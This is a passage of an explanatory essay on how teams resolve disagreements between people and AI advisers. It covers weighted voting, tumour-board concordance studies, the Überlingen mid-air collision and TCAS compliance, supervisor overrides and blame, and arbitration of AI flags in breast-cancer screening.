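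Even a reasonable estimate of accuracy can be very uncertain. An AI that has been right on 18 of 20 alarms has an observed accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Its weight could therefore be as low as 0.8 or higher than 4, compared with 2.54 for the three operators combined. One of Berend and Kontorovich's conditions would require about 5,200 scored cases for the AI alone to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated weights of three operators and a 90% accurate AI are all within 0.5 of their true values. The condition is conservative and fewer cases would often be enough, but a small team is unlikely to have close to 5,200.

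For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. In the worked example, this gives each operator 0.2 and the AI 0.4, which leads to the same decisions as the log-odds weights. The rule limits how much weight an outstanding judge can get, but it is less likely to let someone who has merely been lucky decide the outcome. With either weight, a team should keep separate records for situations that affect accuracy, such as the hours after maintenance, and start new records after a major software update.

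People also weight opinions without calculating anything. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to decide which of two brief displays contained a faint target. Each person answered alone, and if they disagreed they talked and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better than their better member, while very unequal pairs did worse. Their results fitted a model in which people share how confident they are and the more confident one prevails. In this model, a pair can discriminate between the displays with a skill of

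(s₁ + s₂) / √2

where s₁ and s₂ are the members' individual skills. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one has more than about 41% of the stronger one's skill.

Confidence is useful here because it varies from case to case, while a track record is an average. Someone who is usually less accurate may have had a clear view of this case. But the method works only if confidence means roughly the same thing for each person, and an AI's stated confidence may not be comparable to a person's. For the quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied, it was a poor guide to whom to believe.

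*Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi et al., 2015) tested pairs in Denmark, Iran and China on a similar task and found a more persistent problem. The weaker members gave their own opinions too much weight, and the stronger members gave theirs too little. They kept treating each other as near-equals even when they could see a running record of who was doing better, and even when they earned money for accuracy.

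If the same bias applied to AI advice, people would underweight an AI that was much better than they were and overweight one that was much worse. But the experiment tested pairs of humans, who may have wanted to be polite or to avoid blame. People don't need to be polite to a program, and the groups in the reoffending experiment followed the algorithm too readily. The safer conclusion is that showing people a scoreboard may not be enough to make them use it, so a team that wants unequal weights should write them into its rule.

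Equal votes are often good enough among people of similar ability. In *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, Hastie and Kameda (2005) compared nine group decision rules in simulations and checked the main results with people's judgements. Majority and plurality rules performed about as well as much more demanding methods, such as averaging everyone's estimates of each option. This supports a simple vote among three experienced operators. It is weaker evidence for a vote that includes an AI, which may be much more or less accurate than they are.

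### Giving the AI a vote

In a team of two people and an AI with equal votes, the AI decides every dispute between the people. With three people, it can create a tie. If a team has two people and two copies of the same model, each with a vote, the copies need only one person on their side to win. A team may describe all these arrangements as treating the AI as an equal member, although they give it very different amounts of power.

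In *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng et al., 2023), two participants and an AI formed a committee to rank three English essays. All three could discuss the essays and vote, so the AI could join one participant and outvote the other. Participants found the AI's contributions valuable, but it remained secondary because it could not follow the discussion well or build on what others had said. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should have equal power. A researcher was secretly controlling the AI, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to an AI that can vote, but it cannot show whether current models would improve the group's decisions.

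There is better evidence that human and AI judgements can be combined accurately without discussion. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined doctors' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of five language models. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual doctors, individual models, and groups of only doctors or only models. The doctors and the models tended to miss different diagnoses, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

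The weighting formula predicts this benefit for judges with independent errors, and the benefit depends on people forming their opinions without seeing the AI's. The researchers used a formula to combine diagnoses that had been made separately. A team that wants the AI to vote should therefore collect the human votes first, or it will count some of the AI's evidence twice.

An AI's vote may also change if someone asks again, so a member who dislikes the vote could keep asking until it changes. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 real cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer from a South Korean hospital, asking for each recommendation four times in separate sessions. Later answers differed from the first 12.8% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% of the time for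 the older GPT-4o.

Teams can prevent this by fixing the number of queries in advance and counting the most common answer as a single vote. If the answers are evenly split, the AI should abstain.

### Consensus in tumour boards

At a hospital tumour board, specialists such as surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on treatment for patients with cancer. Boards may have more than seven members, and they usually plan the treatment themselves, whereas consensus meetings in breast screening settle disputes between earlier readers. Most studies have compared boards' finished decisions with AI recommendations that the members never saw. These studies show how often AI recommendations differ from a human consensus, but not how specialists settle disagreements about them.

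Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed this research and reported that AI systems agreed with boards in 62% to 76% of cases. The 76% figure comes from Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025), in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, and appears to be a mistake. It matches the study's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, while the study's tables imply that the AI and the board agreed in about 84% of cases.

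The amount of disagreement also depends on how finely a study divides the options. Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025), in *Stage II colon cancer*, compared ChatGPT-5's recommendations with a board's decisions on 179 patients who had undergone surgery. The two agreed in 70.4% of cases when the choices were observation, one drug or a stronger combination, and in 91.1% when the choice was whether to give further treatment. Agreement also varied by type of decision in *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, where GPT-5.5 matched a board on 90.8% of 688 decisions overall, all of those about radiotherapy and 80.2% of those about breast reconstruction.

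Some disagreements happen because the human team has information the AI lacks. In *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, Gehrisch, Kirkgöz and colleagues (2026) found 12 disagreements in 45 cases and traced three of them to incomplete or incorrect referral data. In one, GPT-4 recommended a biopsy because the referral did not mention that three attempts had already failed. If that recommendation had counted as a vote, it would have been based on different facts from the board's. Before weighing an AI's recommendation against a human consensus, a team should check that both drew on the same information.

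Other disagreements arise where the right treatment is unclear. All four models in Jo and colleagues' study disagreed with the board in 17 of the 107 cases. This was more likely when the board had recorded low agreement among its members, but there were few such cases and the size of the effect is very uncertain. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* found that a board and a model tended to depart from guidelines in the same cases. Disagreement with an AI may therefore help identify difficult cases without showing which side is right.

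Boards also disagree with each other. *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations* presented the same written cases to cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. For one patient with stage II colon cancer and an added risk factor, about a third of the centres favoured no chemotherapy, 28% chose one drug and 39% chose a combination. Two centres picked at random would have agreed about a third of the time, so an AI that disagreed with one board might have agreed with another.

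Few studies show what a board does after seeing the AI's recommendation. Liu and colleagues report that Birsin's board re-reviewed the cases on which it had disagreed with ChatGPT, this time with the AI's output, and changed about half of those decisions, which would be roughly 15% of all cases. But the abstract by Birsin and colleagues describes a retrospective comparison and mentions no second review, so the figure needs confirmation.

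At least two other studies report such a figure, although Liu and colleagues call this one the only study that does. In Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues' *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference abstract, an Indian board made its decisions and then saw the advice of IBM's Watson for Oncology, with supporting evidence. The board changed 136 of its 1,000 decisions, most often because Watson had provided newer evidence. The study reported disagreement in only 8% of cases, or about 80, so at least 56 of the changes must have been in cases it counted as agreements. This may be because Watson could label more than one treatment as acceptable. One author had previously worked for IBM Research.

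Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, found much less change. A German board saw advice from two small language models after deciding on 17 patients, and amended one recommendation because a model had pointed out that nobody had followed up an incidental finding on a scan. The state medical association's ethics committee allowed the board to change a decision only if the AI raised something the members had overlooked or misjudged. Board members also rated the models' answers individually, and flagged potentially hazardous information in 27% of ratings for one model and 17% for the other.

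This rule is a useful addition to a consensus procedure because it lets the AI supply a missing fact without giving it another vote on questions the board has already considered. At the works, it would let the AI reopen a decision by identifying a sensor that nobody had checked, but not by repeating its alarm.

A second look can change decisions even if the board never sees the AI's advice. In an earlier Watson study of 638 patients with breast cancer, described in The Hospitalist, the board reviewed the disputed cases again without knowing what Watson had recommended. Dogan and colleagues report that agreement with Watson rose from 73% to 93%, so about three quarters of the disagreements disappeared. Some of the original decisions were up to three years old, and standard treatments may have changed in the meantime. To measure the effect of the AI's advice, a study would need to send some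 disputed cases back to the board with the advice and others without it.

A changed decision is not necessarily a better one. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study in Hyderabad in which ChatGPT and the board partly agreed in 33% of 106 cases. Investigators preferred ChatGPT's recommendation in 19.8% of cases and the board's in 13.2%, but they were judging the advice, not patients' outcomes. In most of the disagreements over colon cancer, ChatGPT recommended more intensive treatment than the board. Moving towards its recommendations could give some patients chemotherapy they needed and expose others to side effects for no benefit. To find out which patients benefited, the hospital would have to follow them and compare their survival, side effects and quality of life.

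## Giving one person, or a fixed rule, the final say

A team that can't wait for everyone to vote or reach consensus can let one named person decide after hearing the others, or it can agree beforehand whose advice will prevail. At the water works, the supervisor might have the final say on whether to close the intake, or a standing rule might require the crew to close it whenever the AI raises the alarm, whatever anyone on shift thinks.

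A supervisor who hears about the cleaned probe can take it into account, but a team following the standing rule can do so only if the rule has an exception for it. A team that always follows the AI is exactly as accurate as the AI, which may still be better than relying on a supervisor who is right less often.

### What each arrangement needs

The person with the final say needs a deadline and authority that everyone recognises before the dispute begins. For example, if a spill would reach the intake in 40 minutes and the gates take 10 minutes to close, the supervisor has to decide within 30 minutes. If a hand sample takes 15 minutes, the technician must leave to take it within the first 15.

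The decider should also be required to hear objections. A junior member may stay silent when asked "Does anyone disagree?", so the decider should instead ask each person for the main reason for their view, then explain how any objection affects the decision. The technician would at least learn whether the supervisor had understood the point about the probe.

A fixed rule needs a clear trigger and exceptions that people can recognise under pressure, and it must not conflict with another rule. Everyone whose actions depend on the rule must know it, including people outside the team.

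A team must use one of these arrangements when it has less time to act than it would take to explain the disagreement. Pilots have five seconds to begin responding to a collision-avoidance instruction, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airlines' trade association (IATA) and the European air traffic agency (EUROCONTROL). That is enough time for a captain to make a decision, but not to hear a debate first.

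### The collision over Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is conventional automation rather than modern AI, but flight crews have been disputing its advice for decades. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and first warns the crew of a possible conflict. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend. TCAS takes no account of what an air traffic controller has told either crew.

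On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Germany's federal air accident investigators, the BFU, published the official account of what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his radar. He was also busy at a second workstation with a delayed Airbus. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

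| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. The instructor, who is in command, orders a descent. |
| 36 | As the Tupolev starts down, TCAS issues an advisory to climb. The Boeing crew receives an advisory to descend and follows it. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The instructor replies, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asks, "Descend?" |
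| 30 | The pilot flying the Tupolev pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the instructor acknowledges it. |
| 27 | The pilot flying pushes the controls forward again. |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing crew to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller is dealing with the Airbus and doesn't take it in. |
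| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot again points this out. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev crew barely discussed the contradiction. According to the BFU, the two pilots at the controls never debated it. The copilot who raised it was sitting behind them and had no assigned task on that flight. The instructor told the copilot whose instruction the crew was following, but not why it should take priority. The copilot did not press the point. How a junior crew member can challenge a captain more effectively is a separate problem.

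The order of the instructions probably mattered. The controller spoke seven seconds before TCAS issued its advisory, and the instructor had already ordered a descent when the advisory came. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. It suggests that the instructor may have trusted controllers highly, had doubts about leaving an assigned path because of TCAS, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. It could not establish which explanation was right.

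The controller's instruction was late, but without TCAS it would have prevented the collision, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended beneath it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would also have moved apart. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A shared rule about which source to follow can therefore be useful even when both give good advice, just as drivers need to agree on a side of the road although either side would work.

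### Rules that pointed both ways

The crews already had written rules, but the rules conflicted. One passage of the Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision. Another prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean the controller came first. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, let pilots use their own judgement.

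The operator's documents named the pilot in the left-hand seat as the Tupolev's commander, while the aviation ministry's documents named the instructor in the right-hand seat. The crew treated the instructor as the commander, and the BFU concluded that he was. A team with a less obvious hierarchy might have lost time working out who was in charge.

The pilots' training had not filled the gap. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course without simulator practice. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but not with a controller who contradicted TCAS. The instructor was also qualified to teach crew resource management, which suggests that general training in teamwork is a poor substitute for rehearsing the particular conflict.

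The BFU accepted that pilots should bear final responsibility, but argued that a pilot has no better basis for this decision than TCAS. The aircraft were approaching each other at about 710 knots in the dark, too fast for anyone to judge the danger by eye until the last few seconds. The crew therefore had little information of their own that could have justified overruling the system.

The technician at the water works does have such knowledge, and the crew there has time to check it. Überlingen is good evidence that people need to know beforehand whose instruction prevails, but much weaker evidence that the machine's should prevail everywhere.

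### The present rule and its exception

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whether a controller's contrary instruction came before, during or after it. IATA and EUROCONTROL now tell pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The exception is narrow and depends mainly on a second, identifiable danger rather than on how confident the pilot feels. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching terrain take precedence over the advisory, particularly below 2,500 feet. A pilot who can see another aircraft and thinks the advisory is mistaken is not excused in the same way, because that aircraft may not be the one that triggered it.

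When an advisory takes an aircraft off its assigned path, the crew must report it, and the controller should then stop trying to direct the aircraft until the crew says it is returning to its clearance. The controller can do this only if the report gets through. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew took 23 seconds to report its advisory, partly because the radio frequency was busy. The BFU also recommended developing an automatic link to send advisories to controllers, so that they would not depend on a radio call.

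A rule can become ambiguous again when organisations summarise it. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, a one-page summary, tells crews to follow an advisory over a controller's instruction. But its list of duties ends with a requirement to obey company procedures, "which may differ from the above". This makes sense if a company needs stricter limits for a particular aircraft, but a company manual that still ranked the controller first would recreate the conflict the Tupolev crew faced.

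A similar rule at the works might require the crew to close the intake after an alarm, unless pressure in the town is already dangerously low. If somebody has serviced a sensor within the past 12 hours, the rule might require the crew to take a hand sample first, if time allows. The technician could then point to a cleaning log instead of persuading two senior colleagues that the AI is wrong.

### Why a clear rule may not be enough

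*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to examine what crews did after receiving an advisory. The study, done for Eurocontrol, covered 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski could not assess 144 of these because the data did not include the required limits on vertical speed.

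They measured compliance in two ways. The strict method compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed at a fixed time after the advisory. The adjusted method allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and then a normal rate of acceleration, and accounted for whether the aircraft was already climbing or descending.

| Response | Strict, 8 seconds | Strict, 12 seconds | Adjusted, 8 seconds | Adjusted, 12 seconds |
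|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No measurable response | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The figure of 34% seems to mean that a third of crews did the reverse of what TCAS advised. Most of them probably did not. Of the 348 responses that the strict method classed as opposite, 315 followed advisories to level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when its crew receives such an advisory. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the standard rate, about 483 feet a minute every second. Three seconds later, the aircraft is still climbing at

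2,100 − (3 × 483) ≈ 650 feet a minute.

The strict method could count this as an opposite response at eight seconds, even though the pilot has done what the standard requires. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method overcounts opposite responses, but they say that choosing between the methods would require data recorded on board.

The strict figures came out first, and they shaped the public reaction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), cited the 34% figure and called the trend "alarming". The adjusted method appeared in a later edition of the study.

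The adjusted results still show a serious problem, especially when TCAS advised a crew to climb or descend rather than to level off. After eight seconds, crews were following 85 of 270 such advisories correctly (31%) and responding too weakly to 104 (39%). The radar showed no measurable response to another 63 (23%). Only nine crews (3%) moved in the opposite direction.

Crews in level flight were the least likely to react. The radar showed no response in 24 of the 38 cases (63%) where TCAS advised a level aircraft to climb or descend. Among aircraft already climbing or descending, the figure was 39 of 232, or 17%. The difference is large, though it rests on few level-flight cases. Perhaps crews find it easier to adjust a manoeuvre than to abandon a steady path because of an alarm.

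The study can't show how often pilots sided with a controller against TCAS, because it did not examine what controllers had said or why crews failed to comply. Its figures measure how well crews carried out the manoeuvre, and only some of the failures may reflect disagreement. Some pilots may have reacted late, misunderstood the advisory or judged it unnecessary. The timings are also imprecise because the radar updated only every four seconds.

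Crews probably ignore advisories to level off partly because they were about to do so anyway. TCAS has no information about where the crew intends to level off, so it often issues these advisories when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude, with another aircraft 1,000 feet beyond. If most of these advisories seem needless, crews may learn to wait. This could not explain why so many crews failed to respond to advisories to climb or descend.

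Reducing unnecessary alarms could therefore improve compliance more than repeating the rule. FlightGlobal reported that the controllers' association asked its members not to make pilots keep up a high vertical speed all the way to their assigned altitude unless necessary, because slowing down before reaching it triggers fewer of these alarms. A crew at the works that had closed the intake for 18 false alarms in 100 nights might hesitate at the next one, regardless of the rule.

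Airlines can also monitor compliance and give crews feedback. Under the adjusted method, airline crews followed 59% of advisories correctly, compared with 40% for business aircraft crews. Differences in training or monitoring might explain the gap, but Michalski and Drozdowski tested neither explanation.

Some Airbus aircraft fly the advisory automatically. IATA and EUROCONTROL tell pilots to watch the manoeuvre and take over if the autopilot does not hold the required vertical speed. The pilot therefore checks whether the aircraft is following the advice, not whether the advice is right. Automation removes most of the delay caused by human hesitation. It would suit the works only if closing the intake wrongly did little harm, because the gates would start to move before the technician could mention the probe.

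Even a crew that knows the rule can follow it only if TCAS is set to issue resolution advisories. Over 14 days, 696 of about 122,000 airline flights spent at least five minutes with TCAS in a mode that gives only warnings. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode.

### A default that a supervisor can override

A team can combine the two arrangements by letting the AI's advice set the default and giving one person the power to overrule it. A well-known example is child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors could override an algorithm's default. A wrong decision in this work can put a family through a needless investigation or leave a child in danger.

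Letting a supervisor override the AI helps only if the supervisor can tell good advice from bad well enough. Suppose the supervisor at the works overrides half of the AI's 18 false alarms and one of its eight true ones. The works avoids nine needless closures but lets in one spill. If a missed spill is ten times as harmful as a needless closure, the overrides do slightly more harm than good, even though nine of the ten were right.

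More generally, overriding alarms pays off only if

false alarms overridden ÷ true alarms overridden > harm of a missed case ÷ harm of a needless action.

A supervisor who overrules the AI mostly on nights when somebody has serviced a probe might easily meet this condition, but one who does so whenever the crew is tired of alarms probably would not.

The effort of overriding the AI also matters. If staff can accept the default with one click but need a supervisor's approval to reject it, some will accept advice they doubt. The extra effort should reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, unless the approval step leads people to check the facts. Requiring staff to write down what the AI did not know would encourage checking better than requiring only a signature.

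An organisation can judge its overrides only if it knows what happened both when the default stood and when someone overruled it. The works can test the river in either case. This is harder for a child-welfare office, because harm to a child may never come to light if nobody investigates. If few mistakes are known among the calls that supervisors screened out, the supervisors may have chosen well, or nobody may have noticed the others.

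### When the decider expects blame

The person with the final say may also worry about being blamed. If a needless closure does harm N and a missed spill does harm M, the best rule is to close the intake when the chance of a spill is greater than

N / (N + M).

This gives the 9% threshold from the voting example, where M was ten times N. A supervisor who expects equal blame for either mistake will be tempted to use 50% instead. At a 30% chance of a spill, the works would be better off closing the intake, but the supervisor would feel safer leaving it open.

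Expecting blame can also make people follow the AI. Suppose the supervisor expects a hundred times as much blame for overruling a correct alarm as for obeying a false one. The threshold for obeying then falls to about a 1% chance that the alarm is correct, so the supervisor will follow almost any alarm, even after the technician has given a good reason to doubt it. The AI is then in effect making the decision, though the supervisor may appear to be.

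Before it was clear that TCAS advisories took priority, pilots faced pressure not to follow them. The manufacturer's guide that the BFU examined warned that crews might be reluctant to follow an advisory because of their clearance from the controller or "fear of later scrutiny by authorities". A captain who followed one would have had to explain leaving the assigned altitude, but under the present rule a captain has to explain ignoring an advisory.

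The response to Überlingen shows how much this can affect a crew's reputation. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described the Boeing's pilots, who had followed TCAS, as the only party to escape criticism. The Tupolev crew had obeyed a controller whose instructions were normally binding, but the BFU still listed the crew's descent against the TCAS advisory among the immediate causes. The BFU's stated purpose was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but a pilot reading the coverage might not make that distinction.

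An organisation can reduce this pressure by deciding beforehand how it will review mistakes. The works could promise to judge the supervisor on what the crew knew at the time, whether the supervisor asked for objections, and whether the decision fitted the agreed threshold. It should apply the same standard whether the supervisor follows the AI or overrules it. Otherwise a supervisor who believes the technician may close the intake anyway because that choice is easier to defend.

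## Sending the disagreement to a third party

A crew that cannot settle a dispute can ask someone else to arbitrate. At the water works, the supervisor could phone an off-shift engineer, describe the alarm and the cleaned probe, and let the engineer decide whether to close the intake. The engineer has not taken a side and can disagree with either one without losing face. But the call takes time, and the engineer knows only what the crew thinks to mention.

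Breast-cancer screening provides the best evidence on how arbitration works when one opinion comes from an AI. Radiologists and AI systems disagree about thousands of women, other radiologists routinely settle the disagreements, and within a few years it usually becomes clear which women had cancer.

### Double reading, arbitration and consensus meetings

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two trained readers examine every woman's images. It usually goes like this:

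1. One reader examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for further tests.
2. Another reader makes the same decision, usually without knowing what the first one decided.
3. If neither wants to recall her, she gets a normal result and an invitation to the next round, two or three years later.
4. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration or a consensus meeting. Some centres also send the cases that both readers want to recall.
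5. The arbiter or the meeting either recalls the woman or dismisses the concern.

European Commission guidance distinguishes arbitration, in which a third reader reviews the images, from consensus, in which the two readers discuss them. In practice, programmes mix the two. Norwegian readers talk first and consult a third if they can't agree, while a German consensus conference includes both readers and a head radiologist from the start. Unlike tumour boards, all these meetings answer a yes-or-no question.

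*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women in Norway, where such meetings decided disputed cases without AI. Of the cancers that screening found, 23% had been flagged by only one of the two readers, so a programme that ignored disputed flags would have missed them. The readers disagreed about roughly 35,800 women. A quarter of these women were recalled, and 8% of those recalled had cancer. Recalling every disputed case would have meant recalling about four times as many of these women.

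Women whose flags the meeting dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer, one that appears between screening rounds, and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next round, compared with women whom neither reader had flagged. The absolute risk was small, at about four interval cancers per 1,000 dismissed women, but large enough that Martiniussen and colleagues suggested following these women more closely.

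### When an AI replaces one of the readers

The largest test of arbitration with an AI comes from two London screening centres. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women to compare a human arm with an AI arm. The human arm used the decisions of the two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with a Google system. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that the centres' rules would have sent to arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged.

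The researchers had 39 months of follow-up, so they could count cancers that the original screening had missed. In the table's "before" figures, a woman counts as recalled if either reader flagged her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
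| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% in the top row is there by construction, since these are the cancers that the original readers' flags had led to.

Arbitration removed most of the false alarms in both arms, as programmes want it to, and the AI arm ended up no worse than the human arm, with an overall sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0%. Both figures are low because they include cancers that nobody found until later. But arbitration also removed most of the AI's apparent advantage in finding cancers years earlier. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 women whose cancers came to light after the original screening, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21.

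Arbitration also can't correct an error that nobody disputes. In the AI arm, neither the reader nor the AI flagged about 250 of the 723 women with cancer, so no panel reviewed their cases.

Replacing a reader with the AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased the panels' arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the other, which already reviewed every flag. Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, and estimated savings in reading time of 36% and 44% at the two centres, but on that assumption their own counts imply savings of about a third at each. The AI could not read the images of another 8.7% of women, who would still need two human readers.

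### The cancers that the panels dismissed

In 93 cases the AI flagged a woman who did have cancer and the panel overruled it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared between screening rounds, and 52 turned up at the next round. For 84 of the women, experts had marked on the images where the cancer was or would later appear, so the researchers could check whether the AI had pointed to it.

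| Where the AI's marks were | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other marks | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other marks elsewhere | 20 |
| On one cancer but not on another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

In 36 cases, the AI correctly flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong spot. A panel that examined that spot and found nothing suspicious had a good reason to overrule the AI. Recalling the woman might not have found the cancer if the further tests had concentrated on the wrong place.

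This problem also inflates the AI's apparent ability to find cancers early. The AI alone caught 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers when judged by whether it flagged the right women, but only 16% and 15% when judged by whether it marked the cancer itself. A different system did no better in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. That system gave the earlier images of ten women with interval cancers an intermediate or high risk score, but marked the right place in only three.

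That leaves 48 women in whom the AI marked at least one cancer correctly but the panel cleared them anyway. Earlier mammograms may explain some of these decisions. Of all 93 overruled cases, 75% had earlier images for comparison, compared with 50% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Panels reported that earlier images, when available, affected their decision about two thirds of the time. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is less worrying, and the readers knew that the AI had not looked at the earlier images. But slow-growing cancers can also change little, so this comparison, which rightly clears most women, will sometimes clear a woman who has cancer.

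False marks by the AI may also have contributed. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer, and a correct mark is easier to dismiss when the one beside it is plainly wrong. The panels said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm, but this is weak evidence because a panel that has just overruled the AI will naturally be dissatisfied with it.

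The readers worked on old cases, so no patient's care depended on their answers, and only one of the 22 had used AI before. With more practice, they might have got better at recognising which marks to trust.

### Whether panels give the AI too little weight

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI read each woman's mammograms, and a flag from any of the three sent her case to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD trial* (Dembrower et al., 2025) reports that the radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI-only flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from a single radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar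 gap for invasive cancers alone, 13% against about 3%.

The PPVs of 22% and 3.4% cover only the women whom the panel recalled, so we can't tell from them whether the radiologists should have listened to the AI more. A panel that recalls only the most alarming images will have a high PPV whoever flagged them. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, nevertheless cite the trial as evidence that consensus discussions underweight AI flags.

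Of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the panel recalled 46 and found about 10 cancers. Of every 1,000 flagged by one radiologist, it recalled 142 and found about 5. If the panel had been as lenient with the AI's flags, recalling 142 women but finding no more cancers, the PPV (the share of recalled women who had cancer) would have fallen from 22% to 7%, still twice the radiologists' figure. The panel's strictness with the AI could therefore account for much of the gap but not all of it, because the AI's flags also led the panel to find more cancers on average.

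However, the average doesn't show whether the panel should have recalled more women, because that depends on the women it dismissed, especially those it nearly recalled. Two studies using other AI systems give some idea of what happens when panels are stricter or looser.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen in which two or three senior readers reviewed every woman whom the AI had flagged but routine double reading had not recalled. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study that added an AI to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women and sent the AI's flags to the regular consensus conference. The German figures below are the results of double reading plus AI minus those of double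 reading alone.

| | AI-only flags that led to recall | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 AI-only flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| GEMINI, Scotland | 4.1% (55 of 1,345) | 20% (11) | 8 |
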